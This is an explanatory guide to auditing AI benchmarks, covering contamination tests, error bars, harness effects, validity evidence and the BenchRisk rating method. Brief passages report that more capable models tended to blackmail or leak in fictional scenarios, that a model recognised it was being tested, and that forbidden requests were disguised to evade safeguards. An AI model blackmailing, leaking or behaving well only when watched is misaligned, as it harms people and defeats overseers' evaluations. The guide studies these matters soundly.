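If a detector finds no evidence, either the benchmark is clean or the detector was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of exposed tasks that an audit can expect to find:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of tasks, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen tasks, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. The factor 2.49 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If e is 0.5, an audit of all 1,000 pencil problems would probably find a leak of about 16% or more, but would often miss a leak of 100 problems. The formula was unreliable for small samples in the team's own experiments, so auditors should also test the detector on known cases.

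A model may be unable to recite data that it has almost certainly seen. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) found that models could reproduce almost nothing from famous tables of data such as the *Titanic* passenger list, which are all over the web. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that earlier contamination also became harder to detect after further reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses.

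A model's solutions can be equally inconclusive. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing solutions with the official ones and found them too different to have been copied verbatim. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. An agent might remember which file contains a bug, for example, and still write its own fix.

### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have trained on a task written after its training data ends, so a sharp fall in its scores at that date suggests it had seen earlier tasks. But the comparison can be very misleading if the later tasks differ in other ways. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release. The later tasks came from a different benchmark and may be harder, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure memorisation.

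A better comparison tests several models with different training cutoffs on tasks that the same people collected from the same source by the same method. If each model's scores drop on tasks dated after its own cutoff, exposure is the likely cause. If all the models' scores drop starting with tasks from the same month, the tasks probably became harder.

This test can miss exposure if a developer's stated cutoff covers only the main stage of training and later stages used newer data. A new task may also be based on an old puzzle or bug report.

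### Newly written equivalents

An auditor can also write new tasks that match the originals. Researchers did this for ImageNet in 2019, and two studies adapted the method to language models in 2024. One, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K.

Human annotators, working without language models, wrote 2,108 problems whose solutions matched GSM8K's in number of steps. Blind re-solving and a quality audit reduced these to 1,375, and the team then dropped more so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally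 well on both sets.

Accuracy drops on GSM1k reached 8% and tended to be larger for models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability. This suggests partial memorisation, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models' accuracy barely dropped, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability, but its synthetic training data may have passed on GSM8K's reasoning without the problems themselves.

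The gap between matched sets therefore measures the total advantage a model gets from a benchmark being public, whether through memorization or tuning. A buyer may find this total more useful than knowing its cause.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for what they call a retro-holdout, a holdout set that someone writes after the benchmark's release. They wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and required the two sets to pass four checks:

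- Models older than TruthfulQA score about the same on both.
- Software that compares meanings finds no significant difference.
- A model trained to separate the two sets does no better than chance.
- People can't pick out the new questions.

Twenty models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the original questions. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, although an earlier study found that Mistral 7B recalled hidden options slightly more often than GPT-4.

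Haimes and colleagues also ran their checks on the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time, and a trained model could tell them from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance. Their own set may not be equally difficult either. One older model's scores on the two sets differed by 3.3 points, with an uncertainty of 8 points, so the check could have missed a difference of several points.

#### Memorisation or harder questions?

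Suppose a model scores 87% on the 1,000 pencil problems and 79% on 1,000 new ones. The gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Memorisation could explain it, but so could this mix of problems:

| Problems | Share of the original set | Share of the new set | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 55% |
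| All | 100% | 100% | 87% on the original set, 79% on the new one |

A model that has memorised nothing can still score lower on a new set of problems than on the originals if the new set has more hard ones. In that case, the gap disappears when the auditor compares scores on problems of equal difficulty. If the model still does better on the originals at each level of difficulty, exposure or tuning becomes more likely, provided the labels measure difficulty well.

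The difference in difficulty may not show up in older models' scores. If 80% of the original problems and 60% of the new ones are easy, a model that passes 10% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones would score 8% on the original set and 6% on the new one, a gap that could easily be chance. A stronger model known not to have seen the answers is a better control. If its score drops 5 points on the new set, difficulty probably explains about 5 points of the first model's 8-point drop.

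#### Results on current models

Recent studies often alter existing tasks instead of writing new ones. Chen and colleagues disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, rearranging and rewriting code, and rewording the issues, without changing what the programs did. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran that comparison:

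| Model | Benchmark | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | SWE-bench Verified, 300 tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSWE | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
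| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | DeepSWE | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

The Gemini model took only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

Renaming caused the largest drop of any single change to SWE-bench Verified, but it may also make code harder to understand. For example, "QuerySet", a sensible name for a set of database results, becomes "LedgerSuite". To check for this effect, Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini again passed 17.3%. This is only weak evidence of memorisation, because the model passed just 19 of these tasks. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which could be missed by chance. The altered DeepSWE tasks may also be harder than the originals.

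Some of the lost advantage probably also came from real skill. Familiarity with Django helps a model fix Django bugs faster, just as it helps an experienced programmer.

### What only developers can establish

Model developers can search their private training data, and they know which data they chose deliberately and how often they tuned a model against a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzle benchmark. A correction said it had also trained on the public test set. The corrected card reports scores from a semi-private set that was not in the training data. An outsider might have suspected training on the test set from a gap between public and private scores but couldn't have confirmed it.

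Developers can also decide not to publish a score. Anthropic found that its training data contained a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text. The company could not easily write equivalent questions for most of the test, so it left the benchmark out of its April 2026 results.

For SWE-bench, Anthropic had an AI model compare every solution with the official fix and estimate the probability that it was memorised. At the check's reference setting, Anthropic removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of the benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation didn't explain the improvement. An outsider with the models' solutions could repeat this check, but it doesn't catch a model that remembers where a bug is and writes its own fix.

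Even a developer who searches all of its training data can't prove that a model hasn't seen a benchmark, because a text search misses paraphrases. The developer also benefits from finding no matches. An auditor should ask for the search method, the matching threshold and the number of matches for each benchmark, and treat a company's claim that it "decontaminated" its data as unsupported without these details.

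## Testing what the scores themselves show

A benchmark can have a correct answer key, a sound grader and no sign of contamination, and still give a misleading score. The score may be partly luck, or it may reflect an ability other than the one the benchmark's creators named. An auditor can look for both problems by analysing scores, starting with luck because a score that mostly reflects chance can't be interpreted.

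### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its creators could have written, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error estimates the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% margin of error is plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The highest score that OpenAI cites in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3% on 731 tasks, so the standard error is 1.5 points and the margin is about 3 points. A small benchmark has a much wider margin. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems, two of them public, and scores normally cover only the other 41. A model that solves 31 of those scores 76%, with a margin of about 13 points, so another model that solves only 27 could easily be just as good.

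Running the same tasks again removes only part of this error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats each result as the model's long-run average on that task plus the luck of one attempt. With K attempts at each task, this gives:

standard error = √((V + W/K) / n)

Here V is the variance of the model's pass rates across tasks, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose a model always passes 60 of 100 tasks and passes each of the other 40 half the time. Its average score is 80%, V is 0.06 and W is 0.10. The standard error is 4.0 points with one attempt per task and 2.6 with ten. More attempts can't bring it below 2.4, because there are still only 100 tasks.

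*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models with two harnesses. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness. If it is 1.5 points, the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a published improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise.

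An average can also hide occasional failures on easy tasks. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, tests models on the same easy questions many times. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models each answered at least 99.3% of the questions correctly at least once. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on every attempt for only 92.4% of the questions. Such a score depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt would be right ten times in a row on only about 90% of the questions.

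#### Related tasks

The simple formula assumes that tasks are unrelated. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this by adding a term for how results in the same group vary together:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the result on task i, and s̄ is the overall score. The sum covers every pair of different tasks in the same group, counted in both orders. Suppose the 1,000 pencil problems were 250 stories with four questions each, and a model that scores 87% always got all four right or all four wrong. Its 1,000 results would contain only as much information as 250 independent results, and the standard error would double from about 1.1 to 2.1 points. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar problem,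 because its 500 tasks come from only 12 projects.

#### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models take the same tasks, both tend to pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the models on each task. Suppose model A passes 870 of the pencil problems and model B passes 850:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 830 | 40 |
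| **A fails** | 20 | 110 |

Model A leads model B by 2 points. If the auditor treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error for the gap is about 3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If the auditor instead compares the models task by task, the standard error is √(Var(d)/n), where d is A's result minus B's on each task and n is the number of tasks. The models differ on only 60 tasks, so the variance is small and the margin falls to about 1.5 points, which means the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

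A paired comparison requires each model's result on every task, so leaderboard totals aren't enough. Testing every pair of models on a leaderboard also produces false positives. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and about nine or ten would appear to differ at the 95% level by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* therefore uses one overall test for a difference among the models. With only two models, this test is equivalent to the paired comparison.

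### The effect of prompts, harnesses and computing budgets

Repeated runs with one setup don't show how much a score depends on that setup. Epoch AI lists the prompt, the scoring method and the company that serves the model among the choices that make two evaluations hard to compare.

The largest gaps come from differences between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports several from HAL, the agent leaderboard that Liu audited. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a harness built for programming and 34% with HAL's general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. An auditor should check the logs for other causes of such gaps, such as the ungraded conversations on HAL's airline tasks.

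The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can affect scores as much as the harness itself. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. In the paper's own tests of seven models, no harness led consistently, and eight of twelve gaps between two harnesses on a single model were within 5 points. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a higher score. In another result the paper cites, a model scored 57.8% with one harness but 52.1% with another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

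Across many benchmarks, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. But a particular model and harness can score higher or lower together than their separate averages would predict. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models with seven harnesses on 274 tasks, Kimi-K3 scored about 7 points lower with Claude Code than predicted. These estimates depend on which models are in the study. GLM-5.3-Flash appeared to gain 4.6 points from the Goose harness, but the gain fell to 1.9 when the analysis left out one other model.

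Changing the harness may even reverse a ranking. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next came first with a harness that included a reviewer (93.6%) and last when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). However, the margins of error overlapped for models with adjacent ranks, and the overall evidence that harnesses affect models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07). This is a reason for buyers to test models in the harness they plan to use.

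There is less evidence here about the effect of prompts alone. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the results with an earlier collection called HELM, whose prompts included solved examples while theirs didn't. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of the models are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that required a free-form response to match a label exactly. The size of the effect is very uncertain because only three models appeared in both collections, and with three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

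Computing resources can change a score too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and least resources. The gap between leading models' scores is often smaller than that. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that didn't affect the results.

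Some limits are deliberate. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI makes a model submit an answer on its next turn once it has used 660,000 tokens, and ends the attempt after a million. A model that needs two million tokens to solve a problem will fail it, so the score measures what a model can do within the token limit.

### What error bars leave out

A margin of error accounts only for chance. If the creators collected more tasks from the same source by the same method, about the same share would be broken, so a larger benchmark would narrow the margin without removing the error that broken tasks cause. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model scored 80.3% with a margin of 3 points, but because some tasks are broken, its score on the sound ones could be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

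In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they fixed these, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The margin of error for one run on 89 tasks is at most about 10 points, so a confidence interval around the worst-affected score could have excluded the corrected score. As with FrontierMath, the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

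### Matching the evidence to the claim

A consistent score on sound tasks still has to mean what people take it to mean. Auditors can look for four kinds of evidence about this:

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the important parts of the construct and little else? |
| Convergent | Do models rank similarly on other tests of the same construct? |
| Discriminant | Do they rank less similarly on tests of different constructs? |
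| Criterion | Does the score agree with, or predict, a result that matters outside the benchmark? |

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) explains how to choose among these kinds of evidence. A claim about something the benchmark measures directly mainly needs content evidence, plus evidence that the result holds in other settings if the claim extends to them. For a claim about a different observable result, such as an exam grade, criterion evidence matters most. A claim about an abstract ability also needs convergent and discriminant evidence.

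They apply this to GPQA, the graduate-level science test:

| Claim about a model with a high score | Evidence that matters most | What GPQA's creators provided |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Content | Expert-written questions on which experts beat non-experts |
| It can answer scientific questions in general | Criterion | A comparison with human experts, but none with real graduate exams |
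| It can reason in general | Convergent and discriminant | A comparison with people who could use Google, which only partly separates reasoning from knowledge |

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective. They used only the evidence in GPQA's own paper, so later studies could strengthen the broader claims. They also consider what happens when people act on a score. For example, an employer might replace scientists with a model that is good only at multiple-choice questions.

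Even the first claim needs checking, because Salaudeen and colleagues warn that GPQA's creators may have left out relevant topics or given some subfields too much weight. An auditor can ask specialists to list the main topics in each science and assign each question to a topic. If 60 questions were about organic chemistry and none were about inorganic chemistry, the claim about "chemistry" would be too broad.

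### Comparing a benchmark with other tests

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found convergent evidence for AgentHarm, a safety test that measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. They compared it with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, which they disguised with three known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.72 among 19 models after adjusting for their MMLU and GPQA scores. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The result supports the claim that both tests measure refusal to help with harm, but not that either measures safety in general.

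Small groups of models can produce strong correlations by chance. Among the team's first seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. The correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

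A program that labels every record "unsafe" can also outscore some models on R-Judge's headline metric, F1. This metric combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The program's F1 is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. On R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69, and five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower. Like the do-nothing agent's score on τ-bench, the program's score is a baseline for judging real scores.

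Desai and colleagues looked for convergent and discriminant evidence on a larger scale. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and kept 48 of the 56. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. Refusal and bias benchmarks often disagreed with others in their own group. A word like "bias" covers many things, so the team doesn't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made.

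Some of the agreement between benchmarks came from their scoring formats. Benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models alike, and in a joint analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept (0.275 against 0.138). Agreement between two benchmarks is therefore stronger evidence that they measure the same concept when they use different methods.

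BBQ is labelled a test of social bias, but its accuracy score may also reflect reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so buyers may have less evidence about bias than they think.

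The method doesn't find hidden capability in every benchmark. Scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted the benchmark's own label much better than any of the three capability labels the team tried.

### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmark scores track capability. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, then combined them into one capability score per model, using the weights that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

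The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of conversations that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so by this measure MT-Bench looks like another capability benchmark. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

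Some correlation is expected, however. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that safety and capability are intertwined, since a more capable system is less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if misused. A model also has to understand a request before it can recognise the danger in it, so even a perfect test of caution would correlate somewhat with comprehension. A low correlation doesn't make a safety benchmark good either, because random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

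The relationship also depends on the metric and the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores. The share of harmless records that models correctly identified as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44).

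An auditor can test whether a safety score adds information beyond capability by comparing models of similar capability, or by adjusting for capability as Wang and colleagues did with AgentHarm. They can also test a model before and after safety training. If the safety score rises and the capability scores don't, the benchmark is measuring something besides general capability.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

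A programming benchmark score is more useful to a buyer if it predicts whether people would accept the model's code. *Research Update* (2025), a small study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compares test results with human judgments of the same agent's code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the proposed changes and judged that none was ready to add to its project.

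Four of the 15 changes had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each. Four changes are too few to establish how often changes that pass the tests are good enough to merge. Even if half of them were, four in a row would be rejected about one time in 16.

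METR (2026) then ran a larger study on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 tasks. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Because maintainers' judgments vary, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

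After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, and others because the changes broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

The gap is large, but its size is uncertain. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of about 13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the model with 34% accepted would score 62% instead of 50%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the models look worse. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

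METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests. It checked 27 tasks and found only one where a valid change had failed the tests. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark might lead one to expect, but 27 tasks is a small sample.

The study is evidence against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR also doesn't object to using the benchmark to compare models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but this difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR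 included only models that were state of the art at release.

### Altering the tasks

An auditor can also test an interpretation by altering tasks and predicting how the answers should change. Rewording a task should leave the correct answer the same, while altering its substance should produce a new one. The problem about 30 pencils in boxes of 12 could change like this:

| Alteration | Correct answer | What a wrong answer might mean |
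|---|---|---|
| A coach needs 30 balls instead of a teacher needing 30 pencils | Still 3 | The model relies on familiar wording |
| The sentence about boxes comes first | Still 3 | The model relies on a familiar order |
| The teacher needs 40 pencils | 4 | The model is repeating a remembered answer |
| The question asks how many pencils will be left over | 6 | The model answers the usual question without reading this one |

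Rewording alone would miss some serious faults. For example, the program that labels every R-Judge record "unsafe" would give the same answers after any rewording. An auditor could expose the fault by editing a dangerous record to make it harmless, because the program would still label it "unsafe".

Altering tasks can also help separate two explanations for the same mistake. In the BBQ question, the auditor could swap the positions of "Maria" and "John" in the passage and the answer options. A model that chooses John both times may be biased, while one that always chooses the first name is probably just reading badly. The auditor could then add that John lifts twice as much as Maria. A model that still answers that there isn't enough information may have learned to give that answer to any question of this kind.

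Some results will change by chance, so the auditor should also rerun the original tasks. If rewording changes 9 results out of 100 and a rerun changes 7, the new wording probably had little effect. The auditor should also look at the direction of the changes. Nine new failures and no new passes would suggest that the new wording is harder, whereas five new failures and four new passes would look like noise. Each altered task must also be checked to make sure it is still sound, because a small edit can accidentally change its difficulty or its correct answer.

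Even after careful alterations to a test, a model may behave differently in use because it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking in two runs of BrowseComp. Recognition matters less for tests of ability if the model can't get hold of the answers, because knowing that a mathematics problem is part of a test doesn't solve it. Tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, are more vulnerable. In the blackmail scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, a model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it treats the scenario as fiction. Neither would show what it would do with a real person's emails. An auditor can make the scenario more or less realistic without changing the choice it presents. If the model's behaviour changes, the score may depend on whether it recognises the test.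 Unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence against this, because the model may have recognised both versions.

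## Weighing the evidence and giving a rating

After testing the scores, the auditor has to combine the results with the documents, the public claims and the operators' answers. Each type of evidence can settle some questions but not others:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | How it can mislead | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | How the creators meant the tasks and grader to work | Whether anyone followed the written procedure | It may describe a different version | Logs and code from the version in question |
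| Public claims | What the creators have committed to, and when | Whether the claims are true | Creators want people to use the benchmark, and other people exaggerate what they said | Data or tests from someone with no stake in the benchmark |
| Operator knowledge | Who paid, who had access and how often developers ran the test | Anything that happened without the operators' knowledge | Operators may leave out embarrassing facts, or a contract may forbid disclosure | Dated logs, contracts and the other party's records |
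| Auditor's tests | How this version of the benchmark behaved with these models | What people intended, or how future models will do | A bug, a small sample or badly matched tasks can produce a false result | The same result from another team with its own code |

*AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets rules for how financial auditors of companies listed in the United States weigh evidence. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Asking staff whether a control works isn't enough to conclude that it does. Auditors also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. If a website, a launch post and an interview all repeat one person's estimate of a benchmark's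 error rate, a benchmark auditor still has only one estimate.

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the auditor of the pencil benchmark starts out 50% sure that no developer trained on the answers. The operators then say that nobody did. They would almost certainly say this if it were true (95%), but they would probably also say it if it were false (80%). The odds rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the auditor should now be about 54% sure.

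The auditor then tests a model on newly written problems, and its score doesn't drop. If that result is 95% likely when the model wasn't trained on the answers and 20% likely when it was, the odds that it wasn't rise by a further factor of 4.75, and the auditor should be about 85% sure that it wasn't. The percentages are judgements, and multiplying the factors assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. But writing the numbers down shows that nearly all of the added confidence comes from the test.

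### Conflicting, missing and outdated evidence

When two sources conflict, the PCAOB requires auditors to do the extra work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider whether it affects the rest of the audit. Averaging the two rarely makes sense, because the sources often describe different versions, dates or definitions. For example, published error rates for Humanity's Last Exam range from 15% to 29%, partly because one team counted conflicts with published papers and another counted disagreements among experts.

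Other conflicts are real. If the operators say that nobody outside has the answers and a model then recites them word for word, the auditor should look for another way the answers could have reached the model, such as a copy on someone else's website. Until the auditor finds an explanation, they should also trust the operators' other statements less. If a conflict remains, the auditor can report both figures and check whether the decision depends on which is right. For example, OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro put the share of broken tasks at 27% and 34%. A buyer who would reject any benchmark with more than 10% broken tasks doesn't need to know which review was more accurate.

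When evidence is missing, the audit report should state whether the auditor searched and found nothing, nobody searched, or the operators refused to answer. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of the documentation for 16 evaluation datasets, uses a simple scale to record what is missing. Two annotators scored each dataset on subjects such as its intended users: 0 if the documentation didn't mention the subject, 1 if the creators mentioned it, and 2 if they made it operational. Missing records are more suspicious when the auditor would expect to find them, for example when a harness saves a log of every run and one week's logs are gone.

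The auditor needs a rating for claims that remain unsettled. Li and colleagues called a result "confirmatory" only if it passed six checks, and none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark did. Three were ineligible, three used an unvalidated grader, two failed a numerical check and two stayed "exploratory". Two of the six checks were still proposals, so no combination could have passed. The lack of confirmatory results is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks.

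Some evidence also goes out of date faster than other evidence. A leak discovered in 2024 still counts in 2026 because it can't be undone, but a search that found no leak in 2024 is little evidence that none happened afterwards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. Benchmark auditors can follow their recommendation to state the assumptions behind each finding and have the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

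### How BenchRisk turns safeguards into a score

BenchRisk, the rating method that McGregor and colleagues devised, turns evidence about a benchmark's safeguards into numbers. Raters work through five steps:

1. They start from a list of 57 failure modes, grouped into the five dimensions of longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility.
2. Each failure mode has a severity from 0 to 1. Below 0.25 the damage is minor, and from 0.75 upwards the failure could make the benchmark useless.
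3. Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, as if it were certain to happen.
4. The raters decide which of 196 mitigations the benchmark's creators have adopted. Each one cuts the severity or likelihood of a failure mode by a set fraction.
5. The benchmark earns points for the risk removed, where risk is severity times likelihood.

For one failure mode, the calculation is:

points = s − s × (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… × (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…

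Here s is the original severity, each a is the fraction by which a mitigation cuts the likelihood, and each b is the fraction by which a mitigation cuts the severity. The score for each dimension is the sum of its points, scaled so that 0 means the creators have removed none of the known risk and 100 means they have removed all of it.

Failure mode 46, which has a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times and keep adjusting a model until its score rises. AILuminate's operators restrict on-demand testing, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public set of sentence puzzles, has no such restriction and gets 0 points.

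If AILuminate adopted a second mitigation that halved the likelihood, the remaining risk would be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12 and the total would be 0.68 points. The second mitigation would add only 0.12 points, compared with 0.40 if it were the only one. A mitigation that halved the severity instead would add the same amount.

Benchmarks can reduce the same risk in different ways. Failure mode 25, with a severity of 0.9, is that a developer builds the grader or the answers into its product. AILuminate earns about 0.7 points for keeping its grader private. WinoGrande earns about 0.8 because its grader only compares responses with a list of answers, and no developer has a legitimate reason to put that list in a product, though a dishonest one still could.

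### Scores for 26 benchmarks

McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks, including these eight:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 | 44 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 | 4 |
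| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 | 0 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 | 5 |
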